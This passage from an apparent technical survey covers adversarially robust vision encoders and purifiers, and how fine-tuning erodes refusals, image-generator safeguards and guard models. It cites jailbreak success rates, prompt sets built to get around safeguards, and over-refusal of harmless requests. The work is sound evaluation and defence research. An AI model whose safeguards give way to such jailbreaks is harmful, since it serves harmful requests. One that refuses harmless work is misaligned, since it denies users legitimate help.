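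Their bound on caption similarities extends to altered images in the same way. For every $z$ within the budget, the similarity to any caption differs from the original model's value on the clean image by at most $2\sqrt{L(x)}/\|\phi_0(x)\|$. If the embedding had a length of 10 and the loss were 0.25, no similarity could change by more than 0.1, so a caption that led by more than 0.2 would still rank first. In practice, a search of only ten steps estimates the maximum, so the true loss may be higher than measured.

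FARE's predecessor, TeCoA, uses supervised training to make the encoder still match an altered ImageNet photograph to the caption for its correct category. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two faults in TeCoA's loss. It involves only the names of ImageNet's categories, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other caption. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. Training could double every embedding's length without changing the loss, but LLaVA uses embeddings at their full length and would receive unfamiliar input.

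The next table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Nobody retrained the rest of LLaVA for the new encoders.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
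| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE beats TeCoA in every column when both are trained at the same attack strength. The captioning scores aren't percentages and can exceed 100. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 71.7% and raised accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 2.9% to 34.9%. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture, clean accuracy fell by about a seventh, from 37.1% to 31.9%. A developer who allows clean accuracy to drop by at most one point would have to reject this encoder on both datasets.

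In OpenFlamingo, the other system tested, however, TeCoA did slightly better than FARE against attacks at 4/255 when both encoders had been trained at 2/255 (13.3 against 11.9). The larger training budget also clearly helped, since only encoders trained at 4/255 fully withstood attacks that tried to make the model write a particular text.

### Limiting the change image by image

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues found in *LORE* (2025) that FARE can lose much of its clean accuracy early in training, especially with a large perturbation budget. To prevent this, they tried adding a retention loss for clean images, $\lambda\|\phi_1(x)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$, with various values of $\lambda$, but improving robustness still lowered clean accuracy a lot.

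LORE instead sets a limit for each clean image:

$$\|\phi_1(x)-\phi_0(x)\|^2\leq\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|^2 .$$

A small second network sets the weight of the retention loss for each image, and training raises that weight where an image exceeds its limit. The weight can then stay low for images that have hardly moved, which leaves the encoder free to become more robust.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a small version of CLIP, averaged over 13 datasets that weren't part of the fine-tuning.

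| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 64.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 54.1 | 39.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |
| LORE | 2/255 | 57.0 | 42.5 | 29.6 | 10.8 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 44.7 | 37.2 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
| LORE | 4/255 | 50.2 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

LORE improves both clean and robust accuracy at each training budget, but its average clean accuracy is still at least 7 points below the original model's. The loss varies widely between datasets. With the smaller training budget, accuracy on STL-10, a set of everyday objects, fell only from 97.2% to 94.5%, but on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it halved from 46.1% to 23.0%.

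The limit guarantees that no caption similarity changes by more than $2\sqrt{\rho}$. At $\rho=0.1$, which Khodabandeh and colleagues used in one experiment, this bound is 0.63, too loose to guarantee that any close decision stays the same. The evidence for LORE is therefore its measured results, which vary between models. On the smallest version of another vision encoder, DINOv2, LORE trained at 4/255 had a clean accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 69.2% for FARE, but was no more robust than FARE at budgets up to 4/255.

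LORE also did better than FARE on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise, and it outperformed the original CLIP on JPEG-compressed images.

### Fine-tuning a purifier through a frozen classifier

Where the downstream model is a frozen classifier, the generative model in front of it can learn from the classifier's errors. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, use this approach for purifiers. The training loss is

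$$L_{\text{restore}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{class}},$$

where $L_{\text{restore}}$ is the purifier's usual loss for restoring images and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the frozen classifier's error on a purified adversarial image. The gradient passes back through the classifier, but only the purifier's weights change. The company could fine-tune its autoencoder in the same way.

Before purification, a random transform damages the image to break up any perturbation. The lightest version hides small patches, and the second adds noise before hiding them. The third hides different patches over several rounds, until the purifier has redrawn every pixel. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning. The robust accuracies come from a search that averages over the purifier's randomness, as Lee and Kim recommend.

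| Transform | Clean before | Clean after | Robust before | Robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches hidden | 93.4 | 93.4 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Noise, then patches hidden | 84.2 | 90.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 |
| Every pixel redrawn | 76.0 | 80.0 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Fine-tuning the purifier raised clean accuracy with the two stronger transforms, probably because the purifier learned from the classifier's error which details to restore. It lowered clean accuracy in one case, from 92.0% to 89.8% with the lightest transform on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. In a separate test with a larger classifier, clean accuracy was still lower with AToP (89.1%) than without any defence (94.8%).

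Lin and colleagues report larger gains under AutoAttack, for example from 59.6% to 72.9%. Those tests used different budgets and a different classifier, so they don't show how much AutoAttack inflated the gain. Given Lee and Kim's findings, the 5.7-point gain for the second transform is the safer estimate.

AToP is too slow for diffusion models. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes with a diffusion model, compared with 62 seconds with the purifier in these tests. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a separate classifier to guide its denoising. The classifier's loss has one term that rewards correct answers on clean images and another that penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for clean and altered versions of an image.

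*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a purifier from a model that fills in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations make this model rely on irrelevant patches, which increases its reconstruction error, so the purifier adjusts the incoming image in small steps to reduce that error. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with a classification loss, as in AToP. The table gives the best version's accuracy in percent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the robust figures.

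| Dataset | Clean before | Clean after | Robust before | Robust after | Robust after, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.03 | 93.11 | 50.57 | 62.13 | 75.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.03 | 69.87 | 24.39 | 29.91 | 40.13 |
| SVHN | 94.91 | 95.39 | 46.57 | 55.90 | 66.12 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved robustness and left clean accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The choice of test still matters in 2026, since the same fine-tuned model scores 10 to 14 points higher under AutoAttack than under the averaged search (last column).

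This affects the claim that the purifier beats adversarial training, in which the classifier itself trains on adversarial images. Dou and colleagues compare the two under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained classifiers score 63.35% on CIFAR-10, 35.65% on CIFAR-100 and 61.85% on SVHN, and the purifier scores higher on all three. But AutoAttack is a much better test of an ordinary classifier than of a randomised purifier, as Dou and colleagues point out for diffusion models. The purifier's results from the stronger search are below these classifiers' scores on all three datasets, though the 1.2-point gap on CIFAR-10 is less than the standard error of about 2 points for a test on 512 images.

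### Is the trade-off inherent?

Each of these methods has a setting that increases robustness but lowers clean performance. For codecs and vision encoders, it is the size of the training perturbations, and LORE also has the limit $\rho$. For diffusion purifiers, it is the amount of noise. When Lee and Kim increased the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first.

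In some problems, no training method could avoid this. In the earlier example, 3,072 weak features together identify the right category 99% of the time, until an adversary shifts them all to look like those of the other category. If there is also one strong feature that is right 90% of the time and the adversary can't change it, a classifier that uses only that feature has 90% accuracy with or without an attack.

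Suppose the categories are "mug" and "bowl", and we want 99% clean accuracy on both. After an attack, a mug has the weak features of a bowl, but in 90% of cases its strong feature still indicates "mug". The same combination occurs in 10% of clean bowls. To get 99% of clean bowls right, the classifier can label at most a tenth of the images with this combination "mug", so it gets at most about 9% of attacked mugs right. No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy in this example, whatever its size or training.

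That proof depends on the strong feature being wrong 10% of the time. People recognise a photograph just as easily after a change of 4/255, so most photographs must contain reliable evidence that survives the perturbation. A classifier that used this evidence as well as people do would lose no accuracy on clean images. On this view, the trade-off comes from limited data, models and training methods.

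LORE's results suggest that imperfect training is at least part of the problem. LORE limits how far the encoder may move, which can only exclude solutions, as Khodabandeh and colleagues acknowledge. With perfect training, FARE would therefore reach an adversarial loss at least as low as LORE's. But LORE was more robust in most tests, which they explain by FARE getting stuck in poor solutions. AToP and AMRM-Pure also raised clean and robust accuracy together in several cases. These gains prove that the earlier models could be improved on both measures, but not that a model can become robust without losing any clean performance. FARE and LORE both remained well below the original CLIP on clean images. Chen and Ma's codec, when trained with the smaller perturbations, came closest to avoiding such a loss, but it still amplified errors considerably.

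Requiring the fine-tuned model to keep the same outputs, rather than equally good ones, creates another conflict with robustness. Suppose two benign images differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at any pixel, and the original model's outputs for them are a distance $D$ apart. The image halfway between them is within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of each. The fine-tuned model's output for that image must be at least $D/2$ away from one of the two original outputs. The model therefore can't keep the original output for each image and also be fully robust around both.

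With a budget of 4/255, this applies only to images that differ by at most 8 steps at every pixel. Photographs of different goods are never that close, but two photographs of the same mug, taken a moment apart, could be. If the original system labelled one a mug and the other a bowl, a robust system has to change at least one answer. The company should want that change because one of the answers was wrong, but a test of sameness would count it as a departure from the original.

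## Weakened safety behaviour behind unchanged ordinary performance

Developers train language models and image generators to refuse some requests, which the company's autoencoder never has to do. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken this behaviour, and ordinary benchmarks can't detect the loss because they contain almost no requests that a model should refuse. Suppose 5 of 10,000 test prompts ask for something harmful. If the original model refuses all five and the fine-tuned model answers them, this changes at most 0.05% of the results. That is less than the sampling error in the company's comparison, which also used 10,000 inputs. On many benchmarks the change would even raise the score, because a refusal earns no credit.

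A developer therefore needs to run both models on a separate set of harmful requests. If the fine-tuned model refuses 300 out of 300 such requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 1% of similar ones. This is only weak evidence of how the model handles jailbreaks, which come closer to testing the worst case than the average, so they need a separate test set and a separate result.

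### Image generators that look better and become less safe

An image generator can become less safe while its pictures improve. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) started with versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been trained by eleven methods not to produce unsafe images. They fine-tuned each version on about 5,000 harmless captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, then prompted it for unsafe images.

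SPQR stands for the benchmark's four scores, all of which are better when higher:

- Safety is $S=1-h/100$, where $h$ measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how harmful the images are, according to two automated detectors.
- Prompt adherence, $P$, is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a harmless prompt and the resulting image.
- Quality, $Q$, is FID rescaled so that the best method in the comparison scores almost 1 and the worst almost 0.
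- Robustness, $R$, measures how well safety survives harmless fine-tuning. The published formula is $R=1/(1+e^{\Delta h})$, where $\Delta h$ is the rise in $h$.

The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{SPQR}=\frac{4}{1/S+1/P+1/Q+1/R},$$

which a single low score pulls down sharply. A model with three scores of 0.95 and a robustness of 0.15 has an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.41. This suits safety, since good pictures don't make up for a safeguard that fails after the next update.

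The harmonic mean is also sensitive to how the tester scales each score. CLIP similarities between prompts and images were below 0.3 even for the best methods, so with the raw values no method could score much above 0.62. RECE, the best method, scored 0.608 with the raw values and 0.956 after Alam and colleagues rescaled prompt adherence. The same three methods stayed on top in nine variants of the formula, so the ranking hardly depends on such choices.

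The table gives results for seven of the eleven methods. The change in FID is for full fine-tuning, and a negative number means better images.

| Method | Safety before fine-tuning | Robustness, full fine-tuning | Robustness, LoRA | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.884 | 0.149 | 0.146 | −63.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.087 | −57.4 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.923 | −14.8 |
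| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.950 | −4.9 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 1.000 | −53.8 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.819 | −11.3 |
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.980 | −1.4 |

FID improved for all eleven methods, and prompt adherence improved or stayed the same. A developer who checked only these two measures would have approved every model, including those with very low robustness. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because several methods had badly damaged the images and further training on good photographs repaired the damage. Safety before fine-tuning did not predict robustness either. STEREO started out safer than RECE but kept much less of its safety under full fine-tuning.

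The robustness scores can't be converted into rates of unsafe images. The published formula gives 0.5 when nothing changes, although the study treats scores near 1 as a sign of stability. The formula also doesn't fit SalUn's score of 0.726, which would require harmfulness to fall by about one point from only 0.2. The scores are therefore useful at most for ranking the methods. A developer should instead report the share of unsafe images before and after fine-tuning, which is easy to interpret.

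Robustness also depended on the prompt set. With full fine-tuning, ESD scored 0.684 on the main set of unsafe prompts but 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell, a set designed to get around safeguards. RECE scored 0.980 on the main set and 0.727 on Ring-A-Bell.

Some results suggest defences. LoRA preserved safety better than full fine-tuning for six of the eleven methods, and in a separate test of four methods, smaller adapters preserved more than larger ones. But UCE kept more of its safety with full fine-tuning (0.942) than with even the smallest adapter (0.923), so using a small adapter doesn't remove the need for a test. Developers can also repeat the original safety training after fine-tuning. In a preliminary trial, this restored 86% of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN.

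### Medical and legal language models

For language models, the broadest evidence comes from *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of 100 models. These included widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, as well as models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves and compared with the originals. The changes in measured safety were large and went in both directions. The same model often improved on one safety benchmark and got worse on another.

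Safety benchmarks can disagree in this way because they test different things. One may test whether a model refuses to give instructions for a crime, while another tests whether it recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. Medical training could plausibly make a model's advice on doses safer and still weaken its refusals to help with crimes. A developer who chooses the benchmark after seeing the results could therefore report either an improvement or a decline. The study's conclusion concerns regulation and company policy, which often rely on safety tests of the original model even though those tests are weak evidence about a fine-tuned version.

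*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese over three-turn conversations and allows two smaller comparisons between medical fine-tunes and their original models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 5.60, and a medical fine-tune of it scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. The larger model's score fell more, but two pairs from one family are too few to show that size was the reason.

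*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, but the models changed in different directions. UltraMedical became consistently safer than its original model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The study suggests that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may make it less likely to refuse. UltraMedical shows that medical training need not have this effect. Each fine-tuned model therefore needs to be compared with its own original.

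### Does the training objective matter?

A developer who has to fine-tune on a given dataset can still choose the training objective. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives, using LoRA and the same optimisation settings for all. Three were plain supervised training, supervised training with a KL penalty, and DPO. Conditional training puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" in front of each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for unwanted behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model learns to behave that way only when asked. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines supervised training with a term that favours a safe answer over an unsafe one.

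The next table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that worked on Llama 3.1 8B (the attack success rate). Each figure is an average over five kinds of jailbreak and several amounts of training data. The 95% margins of error are between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

| Objective | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
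| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

These averages give little support to Vennemeyer and colleagues' conclusion that supervised training and DPO make models more vulnerable, while ORPO and the KL penalty limit the damage. In three of the four columns, the differences between objectives are within the margins of error. On mathematics, supervised training has the second-lowest rate and the KL penalty has the highest. The paper's formula also subtracts the KL term from the loss, which would reward distance from the original model. This is probably a misprint, but it would matter a great deal if the code did the same.

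Averaging over different amounts of training could hide a difference that appears only in longer runs, but the researchers also report that the objectives were similar up to 50,000 tokens of training data and diverged from about 200,000. Models trained with supervised training and DPO ended up the most vulnerable to one well-known jailbreak. But DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers labelled as rejected, which plain supervised training did not. ORPO's good result on mathematics may therefore be due to this extra safety information as well as to the objective.

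In the longest mathematics runs, which used 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of the problems and ORPO solved 60.0%. Their attack success rates were close, at 9.3% for inoculation prompting and 8.7% for ORPO. But inoculation prompting also made the model more likely to endorse statements typical of manipulative or callous personalities, which ORPO did not do to a statistically significant degree.

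### Why training on an unrelated task can affect refusals

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation of why training on something like mathematics would affect refusals at all. They measure the loss of a safety skill by the average KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts that call for that skill. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss is approximately

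$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta .$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly the model's probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction. The theory assumes that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity.

If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would barely move them along these sensitive directions. In a model with $n$ weights and $d$ sensitive directions, only about $d/n$ of a random change's squared length lies along the sensitive ones. With 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 7 million. This is the usual argument that unrelated training should be safe.

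Springer and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can begin this way without continuing to do so. A made-up model with two weights shows how. Let $a$ be a weight that matters for the new task and $s$ one that matters for safety, both starting at zero, and let the training loss be $-a-\gamma as$. At the start, the gradient for $s$ is zero, so training moves only $a$. As $a$ grows, however, increasing $s$ begins to lower the loss as well, and training starts to move it. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $\gamma t^2/2$. If moving $s$ costs $\lambda s^2/2$ in safety, the safety loss is about

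$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

The general theorem has the same form. It requires that safety be highly sensitive to changes in a few directions ($\lambda$), that training barely move the model along them at first, and that a coupling ($\gamma$) bend the path of training towards them. Under these conditions, the safety loss in early training grows with training time $t$ at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$. The spillover theorem instead requires the two kinds of behaviour to overlap from the start.

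If the loss grows with the fourth power of training time, short trial runs are misleading. Training five times as long would cause 625 times the loss, so a safety test after 100 steps could find nothing even though the model changes substantially by step 500. The safety test therefore has to use the version that users will get.

The theorem doesn't show that every fine-tuned model loses safety, because the coupling it requires may not hold for a given task. UltraMedical's improvement shows that fine-tuning can also increase safety. The theory also assumes that the original model already behaves ideally on the safety prompts, so it counts any change as a loss, even a refusal in different words.

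Springer and colleagues report that the geometric overlap between a fine-tuning task and the sensitive directions helps explain the loss of safety in their experiments. Measuring this overlap before a long run might warn a developer of the risk. But their theory implies that a measurement taken only at the first training step would miss movement that develops later.

The same reasoning counts against defences that check only the first step. Blocking movement in $s$ throughout training would work perfectly in the two-weight model, but in a real model the developer would first have to find the sensitive directions, which may shift as the weights change. More practically, the developer should add harmful requests to the retention data, with the original model's refusals as the target. The safety loss depends on the model's answers to safety prompts, so a retention loss on ordinary prompts need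 not limit it. The safety test must then use different requests from those in the retention data.

### Lost ability that looks like safety

A model can also produce fewer harmful answers because it has become worse at answering in general. In Alam and colleagues' results, EraseDiff, another of the eleven methods for image generators, has one of the higher safety scores, 0.988, but the lowest quality score of all, 0.050. A generator that produces poor images will produce few that a detector flags as unsafe, so the safety score alone doesn't show how much the model has learned to avoid unsafe content. When later fine-tuning restores its image quality, some of the unsafe images that return may reflect regained general ability.

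With language models, the developer can separate the two by recording whether the model refused and whether its answer was useful. In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes its chatbot and gives the original and fine-tuned versions 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless requests that resemble them.

| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 950 | 700 |
| Harmful requests answered uselessly | 10 | 240 |
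| Harmful requests answered usefully | 40 | 60 |
| Harmless requests refused | 80 | 20 |

The chatbot now tries to answer 300 of the harmful requests instead of 50, but the failure rate rises only from 4% to 6% if it counts just the useful harmful answers. The damage is limited mainly because most of the chatbot's answers are poor, and a later update that improved its general ability could make many of them useful. The company should therefore report the refusal rate and the rate of useful harmful answers separately.

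A loss of language ability can also look like weakened safety. *JMedEthicBench* is in Japanese, so a medical fine-tune that had lost some of its Japanese might get a low safety score because it misunderstood a dangerous question. Testing each model on harmless questions in the same language and format would help distinguish a language problem from a greater tendency to comply with harmful requests.

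An ability test can't establish whether ordinary performance is unchanged if the models score little better than guessing. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares language models whose final stretch of pre-training used either web text or safety material. After preference training with DPO, the safety version averaged 40.2% on four benchmarks and the web version 41.1%, with the largest gap on Winogrande. On MMLU they scored 25.2% and 25.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The paper recommends reading its refusal results alongside checks of general usefulness and unnecessary refusals.

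### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the opposite error, where a model refuses a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, for example. Safety training can cause this. A test made up only of harmful requests doesn't reveal it, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Most ordinary benchmarks don't reveal it either, because few of their questions look dangerous.

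In the invented table, fine-tuning cut refusals of harmless requests from 80 to 20. That is an improvement for users, but together with the 250 lost refusals of harmful requests, it suggests that the chatbot has become more willing to answer everything. If refusals had risen on both sets, the chatbot would have been safer but less useful. The company can use the same paired comparison on the harmless set as on any other benign test, with a margin for how many additional refusals it would accept.

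An image generator rarely refuses in words, but after safety training it may produce a picture that doesn't fit a harmless prompt. The SPQR scores roughly measure this mismatch. Among the eleven methods, the raw similarity between harmless prompts and images ranged from 0.178 for EraseDiff to 0.294 for SPM. Most scores were close to the top of that range, which suggests that safety training usually did little harm to ordinary requests.

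*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that such scores are too coarse to support that conclusion. A more structured evaluation found that safety-trained models lose significant detail from the meaning of harmless prompts, and that FID and CLIP similarity are insensitive to this loss. The study traces the loss to text embeddings that no longer keep different meanings apart, and proposes a training term that preserves the embeddings' geometry. A prompt for two dogs and a red ball might produce one dog and a blue ball and still get a good CLIP score. A developer can look for such errors by checking objects, numbers, colours and positions one at a time.

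### Guard models

Many systems also use a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests or outputs and blocks the harmful ones. Fine-tuning a guard model can weaken it without lowering its overall accuracy, because harmful messages are usually rare. For example, a guard model might check 10,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
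| Harmful messages blocked | 45 | 20 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 50 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.45% | 99.45% |

The guard now misses 30 harmful messages instead of 5, but it also raises 25 fewer false alarms, so its total number of errors is unchanged. Its developer has to report the share of harmful messages blocked and the share of harmless messages blocked separately, and needs far more than 50 harmful messages to measure the share of harmful messages blocked precisely.

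A guard can also become less effective even if nobody changes it. If a company fine-tunes its image generator to draw cartoons, a guard trained on photographs may no longer recognise unsafe content. The guard is a frozen downstream model, like the classifier that takes the autoencoder's images as input, so the company has to test it on the new outputs.

Safety benchmarks that use guard models to score results have the same weakness. Alam and colleagues used LLaVA-Guard, a general safety classifier for images, and NudeNet, which detects nudity. They chose LLaVA-Guard over an older detector because of evidence that the older one was unreliable, and they warn that both LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet can misclassify artistic nudity and medical images. A generator fine-tuned on medical scans or paintings could therefore seem less safe only because the detectors misclassify images in its new style. Evaluators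 should check a sample of the flagged images, and some that passed, from both the original and the fine-tuned model.
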